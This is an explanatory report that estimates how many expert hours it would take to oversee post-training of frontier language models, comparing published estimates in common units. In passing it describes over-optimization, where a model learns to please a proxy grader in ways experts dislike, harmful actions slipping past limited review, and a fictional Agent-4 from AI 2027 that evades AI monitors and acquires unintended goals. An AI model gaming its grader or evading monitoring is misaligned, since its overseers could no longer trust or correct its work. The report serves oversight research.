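# Estimating how many expert hours it would take to oversee the training of future frontier AI models

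## What an estimate of expert hours counts

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chat assistants and coding agents, in two main stages. The model first learns from bulk text, and then in post-training the developer trains it further on demonstrations, judgments and rewards. Some of the judgments come from people, who need to know the subject when the work is difficult. For example, a physician might judge a diagnosis, and a security engineer might judge a change to server code. An estimate of expert hours is an estimate of how much of these experts' time post-training would use. It is nearly always a Fermi estimate, a rough total that the estimator gets by multiplying a few guessed quantities and hopes is right within a stated factor, such as ten.

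The question has become harder as models have approached the level of the experts who judge them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that human evaluation costs more as a model's written reasoning grows longer and its tasks take more steps. When a model is near or above expert level, evaluators may also need a model's help to find the errors.

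### How expert judgments enter training

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One widely used algorithm samples a group of attempts at each task and compares their scores, so there are far more scores than tasks.

No group of experts could supply all those scores by hand. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one small model to write short stories and another to write plans for research experiments. When they took every score directly from their expert, training consumed up to about 100,000 graded outputs. At one hour each, that would come to 100,000 expert hours, or 50 person-years of 2,000 hours, for a single kind of task. (Their "expert" was a stronger language model standing in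 for a person, so the experiment measures how many judgments training needs and has no bearing on how long a person takes over one.)

Developers therefore put a proxy grader between the experts and the model. A proxy grader is a model that the developer has trained or prompted to imitate expert judgments, and that then scores most of the outputs; a reward model, which returns a single number, is one kind. The loop that Ye and Benton ran goes like this:

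1. Experts judge a sample of the model's outputs. Each final judgment is a label, whether it takes the form of a score, a preference between two outputs or a written critique.
2. The developer builds the proxy grader from those labels.
3. The model trains against the proxy grader. For a while the experts' opinion of its work rises along with the proxy's score. Then comes over-optimization: the proxy's score keeps climbing while the experts' score falls, because the model has learned to please the grader in ways that experts dislike.
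4. The developer stops, collects fresh labels on what the model now produces, updates the proxy grader and resumes.

A quick estimate can easily miss the expert time the third step takes. The proxy's score doesn't reveal over-optimization, so the developer has to keep asking the experts. In the version that steered the story grader with written rubrics, each rubric drew on 10 expert gradings, choosing among candidate rubrics took 800, and each check for over-optimization took 100 more. Most of the expert gradings went to checking the grader, so an estimate that counts only the labels the grader learned from would be far too low.

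Many tasks need no expert to grade the model's attempts. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or compile code and run its tests, so additional attempts add no expert hours. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing test suite, where the model tries to fix the bug and the grader runs the tests. The estimate covers the remaining tasks, such as open-ended research, legal advice or long projects with several acceptable results, where no program can determine whether the work is good.

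The line between tasks that need expert labels and tasks that can be checked automatically is blurred. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs than others. A developer who cares about how code is designed, not only whether it runs, will want expert labels in a domain that people usually treat as automatically checkable. Developers can also take rewards from signals that need less expert work, such as agreement among the model's own answers, though Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. The number of tasks that need experts therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and two careful estimators can disagree about which tasks to count before they estimate any numbers.

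### The formula

The total follows from five inputs:

**H = R × N × t × k × (1 + o)**

H is the number of expert hours, an expert hour being one hour of work by a person qualified to judge the task. The inputs are:

- *R*, the number of runs. A run is one post-training of one model, with all its rounds of feedback. A developer who post-trains one model once has R = 1.
- *N*, the labels per run, including those spent on checking. With 400 labels to build a proxy grader and 600 to test it, N = 1,000.
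- *t*, the hours per review, a review being one expert's examination of one output. If an engineer spends two hours on a proposed code change, t = 2.
- *k*, the reviewers per label. If two engineers examine the same change independently and the developer merges their verdicts into one, k = 2.
- *o*, the overhead: hours that yield no usable label (training, calibration, rejected work) as a share of review hours. If every four hours of review bring one hour of instruction and discarded work, o = 0.25.

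With these values, two reviewers each spend two hours on every label, so 1,000 labels take 4,000 review hours. Overhead adds a quarter, bringing the run to 5,000 expert hours, or two and a half person-years.

That answer depends on how overhead is defined and on the form of the label. Overhead here is a share of review hours. If 25% is instead the share of all paid hours that produced nothing usable, as a data vendor might report it, the same run takes about 5,300 hours. To give a preference between two outputs, each reviewer has to examine both. If each examination takes the full two hours, 1,000 preferences take 10,000 hours, compared with 5,000 for 1,000 scores.

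### Choices that come before the numbers

Most of the room for disagreement lies in what the estimator decides to include.

*One run or a year of runs.* On the figures above, a developer who post-trains twelve times a year would need 60,000 hours, assuming that nothing carries over between runs. Some labels and graders will carry over, but how much is unclear. In Ye and Benton's experiments, agreement between proxy and expert fell as the model trained, so they had to keep collecting new labels on new outputs.

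An estimate can count only the hours experts spend judging a model's work, or also the hours they spend writing tasks, tests and demonstrations. The professionals whom AI companies hire through brokers do both. They write complex prompts, evaluate the model's reasoning and grade its outputs, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answer. Writing tasks can take a lot of time. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of one training task, grader included, at $200 to $2,000. Mercor, one of the largest brokers, told Dagens PS that it pays its experts $111 an hour on average. At that rate, the price of a task would buy between 2 and 18 hours. This is an upper limit, since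 part of the money goes to engineers, managers and the vendor's margin. Even so, a task with an automatic check can take a full day or more of expert time to write and none to score.

The broadest scope includes all human data for post-training. Daniel Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates the cost of this data in dollars, partly from the revenue of data-labelling companies. The conclusion in its title could be correct even if the hours spent judging outputs were modest.

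An estimate can count only the expert hours spent overseeing training, or it can also include hours spent reviewing the deployed model's riskier actions. Review hours after deployment grow with usage and bear no fixed relation to N. They also come with deadlines, because a system that has to wait for a reviewer sits idle.

An estimate of expert hours depends on who counts as an expert, and pay for helping to train models varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed-matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Simple annotation pays $12 to $25 an hour, according to Dagens PS. An estimate that includes simple annotation can reach a large total without implying any scarcity. By contrast, Mercor's chief executive told reporters that demand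 for the experts in his network is three to four times what the company can supply.

A stricter definition of "expert" also causes problems, because a real expert's competence is narrow. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that span several fields, so that no single specialist can confirm the right answer. Its method shows a specialist one candidate answer, which the specialist either confirms or confidently rejects. A rejection gives some information, but much less than a confirmation. Requiring true experts for such tasks therefore means using several for each label or collecting a larger number of weak labels.

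The estimates below count only the hours experts spend judging outputs and checking proxy graders during one training run. An expert is anyone qualified to judge the task. Because the estimates cover one run, R is 1 and the formula shortens to H = N × t × k × (1 + o). The result is a lower bound on the total expert hours a developer would need, since it leaves out the year's other runs and the time spent writing tasks.

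### Why the hours matter

The case for counting expert hours comes largely from a short post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). Scalable oversight is the problem of judging whether an AI's action is good by methods that keep working when the AI is very capable. Researchers usually illustrate it with an AI so far beyond people that nobody could understand what it is doing. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is one where people could work out whether any particular action was good if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each.

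Shlegeris argues that because training requires oversight of many actions, a project will spend far less than its whole budget on human labour for each one. That amount determines how subtle a flaw the overseers can catch. A flaw that would cost more than the entire project to find is, in practice, impossible for the project to find. He expects the early dangerous models to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that one of their harmful actions would go undetected if the whole project scrutinised it, but very plausible that it would go undetected in the few hours the project had set aside.

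A reader commented on the post to ask what it would mean to understand an action, and the discussion that followed included an example. An AI is told to add a feature to a code base, writes the code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate how good the change is and determine whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. To do that, the reviewer needs to know the relevant parts of the code base, the purpose of the change and what the AI's tests cover, and may want to read the full record of what the AI did. The expert hours cover the time needed to judge how good the submitted change is, which doesn't require knowing the best possible solution.

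The argument assumes that more time helps. Another commenter, who agreed with the quantitative framing, raised the known problem of obfuscated arguments, in which the error in a chain of reasoning is so well hidden that nobody can readily find it. To the extent that frontier models produce work like that, an estimate of hours understates the problem.

The budget per action depends on how many labels training needs. For this reason, Shlegeris considers it extremely important to know how much very powerful models learn from each label. If larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels than developers do now and spend far more on each. The number of labels also affects what kind of organisation a developer needs. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), Jacob Hilton observes that a developer who needs a lot of data has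 to delegate, which requires training materials, quality control and defences against people who insert errors on purpose. A commenter gave the example of Google, which had thousands of professional raters learn a 200-page handbook on what makes a good search result. A developer who needs little data could scrutinise every item intensely.

### Running the formula in both directions

A forward estimate starts from the inputs and ends in hours, as the worked case did. It suits someone who has to plan hiring. Shlegeris's argument calls for the inverted estimate, which starts from a fixed budget of B hours and asks how long the experts can spend on each label:

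**hours per label = B ÷ (N × (1 + o))**

Suppose a developer has ten experts for a year, which gives 20,000 hours, and overhead is again 25%. With 1,000 labels, each label gets 16 hours, or 8 for each of two reviewers. With 10,000 labels, each reviewer gets 48 minutes per label. Inverting the estimate this way replaces the question of whether 20,000 hours is a lot with the question of whether a good engineer can judge this kind of change in 48 minutes, which a practitioner can answer from experience.

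The division yields an average, and an even split may be a poor use of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) trained a model on yes-or-no classification tasks using accurate labels at a nominal $1 each and error-prone ones at $0.10. Buying only the cheap labels worked best at budgets up to $64, and buying only the accurate ones worked best from $1,024 up. In between, a mixture did best. The tasks were standard benchmarks and a small model produced the cheap labels, so those thresholds will not carry over to expert review of frontier models. But if the pattern holds there, a sensible developer would buy many quick judgments and a few very slow ones, and a single value of t would describe neither.

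Both directions depend on N, the number of labels, which varies with the training method. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match one trained on 200,000. At a fixed budget, using a tenth as many labels leaves ten times as long for each.

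## The existing estimates in common units

Few people have estimated the expert hours needed, and some of the better-reasoned estimates are in comments on other people's posts. The estimates range from a few hundred hours to 40 million. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but more of it comes from people counting different things in different units. For example, one commenter used days per label, while other estimators used dollars or full-time employees.

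The estimators mostly did not convert their figures to expert hours. A dagger (†) marks each figure converted for this report. As before, a person-year is 2,000 hours, and a working day is eight hours.

No existing estimate includes every input of H = N × t × k × (1 + o). The more detailed ones include the number of labels (N) and a time or price per label, but none includes the number of reviewers per label (k) or the overhead (o).

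### Hundreds of hours, or hundreds of thousands

In a 2022 post, Jacob Hilton asked how much human data developers will eventually need to align a model, that is, to train it to do what they intend. He hoped theorists could settle the question. He gave no total, but he set out reasons to expect the amount to be small and reasons to expect it to be large.

N may be small for several reasons. Larger models learn more from each example, especially after training on bulk text, so a given task should require less data over time. Developers may need high-quality human data only in the last few of many training rounds. Models might also do most of the reasoning about which outputs are good for people, so people would need to supply little. At the extreme, a model could learn everything about how people evaluate its work without any labels, and would then need only a tiny amount of human data to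 make the outcome of that evaluation its goal. Hilton argues that the instruction to do what people intend contains very little information if the model already understands what it means.

Other considerations suggest a large N. Reinforcement learning is slow because a reward carries little information about each attempt. A model that starts from nothing needs tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn to play simple video games very well, so the requirement could fall a long way and still be large. For models trained from scratch, the formulas that relate performance to model size and data have a separate term for each, which implies that increasing size can replace only so much data. Those formulas do not apply to models that have already learned from bulk text, but Hilton expects that they also need some minimum amount of data. He is also wary of the shortcuts, because training in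 which models do most of the evaluating might be unstable, and a model that knows exactly how people evaluate it might exploit the process.

N may also be large, especially for models near or above expert level, because developers will want smarter models to do harder and more specialised tasks. Hilton thinks the amount that people have to specify may grow as a result. Larger models may need fewer labels for each task, but their developers will train them on more tasks, so a forecast of N has to account for both trends.

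Hilton also doubts that the answer should be one number. A developer may collect a large amount of rough data as well as a small amount of careful data, so he asks for the probability that the model ends up aligned at each mixture of quantity and quality. Every estimate below gives a single point, and only one includes both kinds of data.

The estimate in hours comes from a commenter under the post, who thought it reasonable to aim for a quantity of human data "within 2 OOM" (two orders of magnitude) of RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. When Hilton asked whether that meant a hundredth as much data or a hundred times as much, the commenter said a hundred times, as an upper limit. The commenter added that a good goal would be under a few hundred hours of feedback, because developers would readily accept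 so small a requirement. The commenter expected the method to rely heavily on unlabelled data, and offered only intuition as support.

Hilton replied that the two targets are incompatible. Recent RLHF projects had used on the order of thousands of hours of human feedback. A hundred times that is between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours†, or 50 to 500 person-years†, which is hundreds or thousands of times the commenter's goal.

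He also thought a developer could afford it. He considered it pretty likely that developers would pay at least 1% of total training costs for alignment, because people do not want to die, and that this would cover significantly more than a hundredfold increase in human data. At $100 an hour, 100,000 hours cost $10 million†, which is 1% of a $1 billion training effort†. A million hours would cost 1% of a $10 billion effort†. No training run in 2022 came close to that, so the argument depends on much larger future runs or cheaper labour. At $20 an hour, 1% of $200 million pays for the 100,000 hours†.

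Hilton's higher figure is the number of hours a worried developer could buy, so it is a rough ceiling and doesn't show how many hours training needs. His "thousands of hours" is a better guide to need, although it covers human feedback in general, which need not come from experts. If a labeller took five minutes to compare two short replies, 5,000 hours would produce 60,000 labels†, while a physician who spent five hours on each difficult case would produce 1,000† in the same time.

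Another commenter pointed out that, however many hours experts spend, many different models could reach the same score on a set of training data, and some of them would behave badly elsewhere. Hilton agreed that good data doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations, and said he had meant only that bad data can cause a failure by itself. The estimates therefore cover the expert hours needed to give the right training signal, which may not be enough to ensure good behaviour.

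### Ten hours or five days on each label

A more detailed estimate comes from a commenter in an online discussion of how to train models on very long inputs. Some models accept a million tokens or more at once (a token is a word or part of one), and it would cost too much to have people read many different inputs of that length from scratch. The commenter guessed that developers were training on short inputs and relying on the good behaviour generalizing to long ones.

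The commenter then described how a developer could supervise the long inputs directly. After a lot of feedback on short inputs, a model might need only thousands of judgments on long ones. A budget of $2,000,000 for 1,000 samples allows $2,000 per sample, which might buy ten hours from an experienced software engineer. That implies $200 an hour† and 10,000 hours† in total, or five person-years†.

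The number of hours per sample is sensitive to N. The commenter guessed that "1,000s" of samples would suffice, then divided by exactly 1,000. The budget fixes the total at 10,000 hours, so 5,000 samples would get two hours each†.

Ten hours is also too short to read an input of this length in full. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute†, so an engineer with ten hours has to search the input and sample from it. The commenter thought that anyone who spent this long on a label would almost certainly have another model help work out the right score. With that help the engineer may not need to read everything, but the label then depends partly on how good that model is.

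The same commenter also sketched a more expensive plan, in which the developer trains the reward model on hundreds of thousands of weak labels and 1,000 very good ones. One part of the model learns to predict the weak label, and another learns to predict the difference between the weak label and the good one. The model then needs the good labels only to learn the correction, which should take fewer of them than learning the whole judgment.

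Each careful label takes five days of work under the plan. With 100 skilled employees, 1,000 labels take 50 days, which the commenter thought was not too bad a delay. The total is 5,000 person-days, or 40,000 hours† (20 person-years†). At the $200 an hour implied by the ten-hour plan, it would cost $8 million†.

A total in hours doesn't show how many calendar days the labelling must take. If all the labels were independent, a developer could hire 1,000 people and finish in a week†. But a developer who trains against a proxy grader needs fresh labels on the model's new outputs, which nobody can judge until the model produces them. If the developer spread the 1,000 labels over five rounds, labelling would add at least 25 working days†, even with unlimited staff. The commenter pointed out that the delay could be smaller if training continued while the labels came in.

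Both plans depend on the proxy grader. Without one, experts would have to do the 100,000 or so gradings that Ye and Benton's experiments could use. At ten hours each, that would take a million expert hours†, a hundred times as many as the ten-hour plan requires.

The commenter's figures leave out several things that would add hours:

- *Reviewers and overhead.* The commenter has one person judge each output and counts no wasted time. With two reviewers per label and 25% overhead, as in the worked example earlier, the ten-hour plan rises to 25,000 hours† and the five-day plan to 100,000†.
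- *The weak labels.* The commenter did not say who or what would produce them. If people did, at six minutes each, 300,000 weak labels would take 30,000 hours†, though these need not be expert hours. If a model did, they would take almost none.
- *Everything except long inputs.* Both plans assume that the model has already had plenty of feedback on short ones, and they leave out the hours that this took.
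- *Checking.* If the 1,000 labels are all for training, the checks for over-optimization need more.

The commenter doubted that anyone had started putting this much effort into labelling, but thought developers plausibly should. The figure of 1,000 labels was a guess too. The commenter also said that surprisingly few experiments had tested how efficiently this kind of training carries over to a new domain.

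### What a dollar estimate implies in hours

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang made their estimates in dollars to compare the cost of human data with the cost of computing. Their 2025 post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, makes the comparison for the market as a whole and for two particular models.

One market estimate compares the combined estimated 2024 revenue of large data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the reported computing costs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. Labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing. The computing figure covers only the final training runs, not the data centres or earlier research, so a fuller count would lower the ratio. The labelling figure includes all the companies' revenue, whatever the customer or kind of work.

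Scale AI's 2024 revenue of about $870 million puts a loose upper limit on the hours it paid for. That would cover 8.7 million hours† at $100 an hour, or about 35 million† at $25 an hour, the top rate that Dagens PS gives for simple annotation. The true number must be lower, since the company also pays its own staff and keeps a margin. The revenue figure also doesn't show how many of the hours came from experts.

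The two case studies are closer to an estimate for one run. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model whose developers used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang assumed that each sample would cost $100, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the run's $500,000 computing cost. SkyRL-SQL is a much smaller project that trained a model to turn questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang put the cost of its 600 annotations at about $60,000, or again $100 each†, while the computing cost $360.

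Zhu and Kang don't give a wage for converting their $100 per sample into hours, so the table shows the hours it implies at several wages. Every figure outside the first column is a conversion.

| Assumed wage | Time per sample | MiniMax-M1 (140,000 samples) | SkyRL-SQL (600 annotations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 an hour | 4 hours† | 560,000 hours† | 2,400 hours† |
| $50 an hour | 2 hours† | 280,000 hours† | 1,200 hours† |
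| $100 an hour | 1 hour† | 140,000 hours† | 600 hours† |
| $200 an hour | 30 minutes† | 70,000 hours† | 300 hours† |
| $400 an hour | 15 minutes† | 35,000 hours† | 150 hours† |

The totals fall as the wage rises because the price per sample is fixed. If harder work needs both better-paid people and more time, one would expect the totals to rise. An attorney who charges $400 an hour probably can't write and check a hard legal problem in 15 minutes, so the assumed price is too low for that kind of task. It is safer to estimate the time per sample directly and use the wage only to check the cost.

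Zhu and Kang's conclusion is much more robust than any number of hours derived from it. They point out that if their data costs were ten times too high, the data would still cost roughly 3 times as much as the computing for MiniMax-M1, and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. But a tenfold error in either direction would put the estimate for MiniMax-M1 anywhere from 14,000 to 1.4 million hours†, even with the wage fixed at $100 an hour.

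The true number of hours could be higher or lower than these estimates. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported costs of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those rates, 140,000 tasks would cost $28 million to $280 million†, or 280,000 to 2.8 million hours at $100 an hour†. Some tasks take even more work. Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, has described each one as a week's work for one engineer. The estimates could also be too high, because the $14 million is what the data would have cost if people had labelled it. MiniMax did not give its labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that a developer can take labels from another model instead. Where MiniMax did that, or reused existing problems, the real hours could be far below any figure in the table.

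Even a correct total would measure a different kind of work from the estimates above. Zhu and Kang focus mostly on reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, where experts write the problems but spend no time judging the model's attempts.

### Twenty thousand people recording their work

The largest total comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025 about how AI might develop, written by forecasters who say they are highly uncertain. In January 2027 of the scenario, an invented company called OpenBrain is post-training Agent-2, a model almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running machine-learning experiments. In addition to using other training data, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for people to record themselves solving long tasks.

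A footnote in *AI 2027* puts the cost of roughly 20,000 full-time equivalents, each working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour, at $4 billion a year. Together they would work 40 million hours a year†. The footnote does not explain where the 20,000 comes from. The main text mentions only billions of dollars, so the head count may have been worked out from the budget.

Forty million hours produce a million recordings if each task takes a 40-hour week†, or 40,000 if each takes six months (1,000 hours)†.

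An online critic of the scenario singles out this figure, arguing that a model can't learn to carry out projects lasting months from finished products alone. It needs records of whole workflows, including the inputs, failed attempts and feedback that led to the result. The critic gives the example of a dataset of research papers, from which a model could learn that earlier experiments inspire new ones only if the dataset also included the earlier papers each author drew on. Hardly any workflow records are public, and the critic thinks synthetic data won't fill the gap because models can't yet produce good work of that length. People would have to make the records by hand.

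The critic doesn't know whether 20,000 people would be enough, and thinks they could be more than enough or not nearly enough. The answer depends on several open questions:

- Can companies assemble workflows from the records of past projects, or do they have to commission new ones?
- How many samples does the model need, and is that closer to the scale of bulk-text training or of post-training?
- Would records from mediocre companies do, or would they make the model worse?
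- Would a still more capable model need even longer recordings?
- Would recordings of coding projects help with other professions, or with laboratory science?

The critic estimated the delay in the arrival of highly capable AI with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. The inputs are rough answers to these questions. The critic expects a delay of anywhere from a few years to several decades. The simulation doesn't estimate total expert hours, but a short calculation shows why the range is so wide. If each sample is a six-month recording, 1,000 samples would take a million hours, or 500 people working for a year†. A set of 140,000 samples, the number MiniMax-M1 used, would take 140 million hours†, or 20,000 people working for three and a half years†. The critic says that past some point the limit is the number of willing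 and qualified people, whatever the budget.

These figures cover the time it takes to produce work for the model to imitate, but the recordings would also need some judging. The critic notes that filtering out gibberish is relatively easy, but it may be hard to tell whether a months-long project was done well. If an expert spent 5% as long checking each recording as someone had spent making it, 40 million hours of recordings would need another 2 million hours of review†. That is 50 times the five-day plan for long inputs†, and it does not include judging the model's own work.

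Later in its story, *AI 2027* also describes the training of Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. People play almost no part in judging it. Copies of Agent-4 and its predecessor, Agent-3, monitor its behaviour and evaluate its performance and alignment, and those evaluations serve as the training signal. Outside a narrow range of claims that can be checked, this process can't distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, and Agent-4 ends up with goals its developers did not intend. A story can't show that this would happen. Although the scenario describes the training in detail, it gives no figure for expert review at this stage.

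### Newer work without a total

A search for explicit estimates from 2025 and 2026 found no others that give a total in hours. Two recent discussions of data bottlenecks are related, but they disagree about how much human work future training will need.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow AI systems' rapid improvement of AI software but not stop it. Today developers raise the quality of their data by drawing on what people already know, either by paying for expert demonstrations or by setting tasks in which a model has to rebuild software that people have written. Once models surpass the best humans, that source runs out and the models have to create better data themselves, for instance by spending more time thinking about each example. The author expects this to be harder, but expects human experts to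 keep contributing until fairly late in the process.

According to the same article, an expert's hour might keep its value for a while after models overtake the expert, because it is easier to set a difficult challenge and verify the answer than to solve it. People already build training environments in which models learn to outperform any human demonstration. This supports estimates in which experts write and check hard tasks. It gives less support to estimates in which experts read and judge open-ended work, since verification may be the difficult part there.

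The Forethought author expects AI systems to design learning algorithms that need no more examples than a person does, and thinks developers could gather the data for these algorithms in a few months. If that is right, a model could learn a job from a small fraction of the recordings OpenBrain buys.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes the opposite case, that better learning algorithms don't help when the data does not exist, either because it is in people's heads or because nobody has run the study. In its example, every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the job and answers the AI's questions. One person cited in the article suspects that a developer would need months of this just to begin, and that the first round would not work. TSMC has roughly 80,000 employees, so three months of recordings at 500 hours per employee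 would come to about 40 million hours†, as much as OpenBrain buys in a year.

Neither article estimates how long experts would spend judging a model's work. For a model above expert level, the search found no source that multiplies the number of labels by the hours per review, the reviewers per label and the overhead.

### The estimates side by side

The table collects the totals. "Not given" means the estimator did not state the input and it cannot be inferred from the other figures.

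| Estimate | Labels | Hours per label | Reviewers per label | Total | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter's goal, under Hilton's post | Not given | Not given | Not given | Under a few hundred hours | Human feedback to align one model, with unlabelled data doing much of the work |
| Hilton on RLHF in 2022 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Thousands of hours | Human feedback in RLHF projects at that time |
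| Hilton on what developers could afford | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours† | Human feedback that 1% or more of future training costs could buy |
| Long inputs, ten-hour plan | 1,000 | 10 | 1 (implied) | 10,000 hours† | Judging outputs on long inputs |
| Long inputs, five-day plan | 1,000, plus hundreds of thousands of weak labels | 40† | 1 (implied) | 40,000 hours†, without the weak labels | Judging outputs on long inputs |
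| Zhu and Kang, MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 samples | 1 to 2† | Not given | 140,000 to 280,000 hours† | Producing training samples, at $100 to $50 an hour |
| Zhu and Kang, SkyRL-SQL | 600 annotations | 1 to 2† | Not given | 600 to 1,200 hours† | Producing annotations, at $100 to $50 an hour |
| *AI 2027* | Not given | Not given | Not given | 40 million hours a year† | Recording people as they do long tasks |

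If "a few hundred" means 300 hours, the largest total is about 130,000 times the smallest†, or five orders of magnitude. Roughly three of those five come from counting different things. The MiniMax-M1, SkyRL-SQL and *AI 2027* rows are for time spent producing data, and Hilton's figure of 100,000 hours or more is an estimate of what a developer could pay for. The remaining rows estimate, or aim to estimate, the hours people spend judging a model's work, and they range from a few hundred hours to 40,000, about two orders of magnitude.

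Dividing a year's hours among several runs would explain less. If OpenBrain's 40 million hours served twelve runs, each would get 3.3 million†, still far above every judging estimate. That division would also make little sense in the scenario, since OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and never really finishes.

Disagreement also explains only part of the remaining two orders of magnitude. The commenter under Hilton's post gave "a few hundred hours" as a convenient target, not as a prediction for current methods. The thousands of hours for RLHF come from past projects on easier work than a frontier model now does. Only the two plans for long inputs estimate what careful expert judgment would take. They have the same author and the same N, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The fourfold difference between them comes entirely from the hours per label.

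The ten-hour plan uses 10,000 hours, which is not much more than the thousands of hours that RLHF used in 2022. That would be enough time for 120,000 five-minute comparisons†, but the ten-hour plan spends it on 1,000 judgments. On these figures, moving from quick feedback to careful expert review doesn't require many more hours, as long as the number of labels can fall by a factor of about a hundred. But the hours would have to come from engineers at $200 an hour, who are harder to find than general contractors.

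The estimates for long inputs also cover only one kind of work, judged by one profession. A developer who needed 1,000 careful labels in each of ten fields, such as law, medicine and chemistry, would need 100,000 to 400,000 hours†. With two reviewers per label and 25% overhead, that becomes 250,000 to 1,000,000 hours†, the range that Hilton thought a future developer could afford. The total could be up to ten times larger if each field needs its own 1,000 labels than if feedback in one field carries over to the others, whereas going from ten hours to five days per label increases it only fourfold.

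## How many expert labels a run needs

Developers have published label counts since 2017, so an estimate of N can at least start from public figures. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and video-game agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the training of an openly released chat model. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports labels on individual steps of solutions to math problems.

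| Work | What people judged | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of video clips, one to two seconds each | Several hundred to several thousand per task |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Rankings of four to nine answers to one prompt | 33,000 ranked prompts, plus 13,000 prompts with a demonstration |
| *Llama 2* | Pairs of chat responses | Over 1 million |
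| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Single steps of a written solution | 1,085,590 steps in 101,599 solutions |

The rows count different things. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 InstructGPT prompts yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons†. (A dagger marks a figure calculated from a source's numbers.) But the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The number of independent judgments is therefore closer to 33,000. In the mathematics project, the million labels come to about 11 per solution†, and a labeller who reads a solution once can supply all 11. An estimate can multiply a million labels by the time per step, or 100,000 solutions by the time per solution, but N and t have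 to use the same unit.

None of these counts carries over to experts judging a frontier model. The people who compared the 2017 clips were not experts. They read a description of one or two sentences and answered the average query in three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons that taught a simulated robot to move took less than an hour†. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs, which are not professional qualifications. The outputs that people compared were also short, averaging 284 tokens, or about 210 words, in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)†. The mathematics labels are the closest to expert work, since the labellers had to follow an argument, but each label covers a single step.

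The old counts are of labels developers bought when each one took seconds or minutes, so they had little reason to economise. A developer who pays an engineer for ten hours per label needs to know how few labels would be enough, and researchers have only recently begun to test that directly.

### Training against a grader that learns from experts

Ye and Benton ran the most useful experiments for this purpose. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, wrote research plans from proposals for AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert. Each grading consisted of a written critique and a score out of 100.

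Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve, and judged each method that needed less expert labeling by the share of the gains it recovered.

| Task and method | Expert gradings | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, expert scores every output | About 150,000† | 100% by definition |
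| Stories, grader with a written rubric | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
| Stories, grader with sample gradings for each prompt | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader, smallest batches | About 7,500† | About 80% |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader, largest batches | About 50,000† | 100% |
| Plans, grader with a written rubric | About 3,000† | About 35% |
| Plans, fine-tuned grader | About 10,000† | 100% |

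Ye and Benton report most of these results as ratios: 50, 20 and 3 times fewer gradings for the stories, and 30 and 10 times fewer for the plans. They give the number of gradings used in direct training only as an order of magnitude, about 100,000. For the stories, 3,000 gradings were 50 times fewer than direct training used, so direct training must have used closer to 150,000†.

The rubric method leaves the grader itself alone and improves its instructions. For the stories, one round went as follows:

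1. The expert grades 800 of the model's current stories, 16 for each of 50 prompts. These gradings go into a store for reuse.
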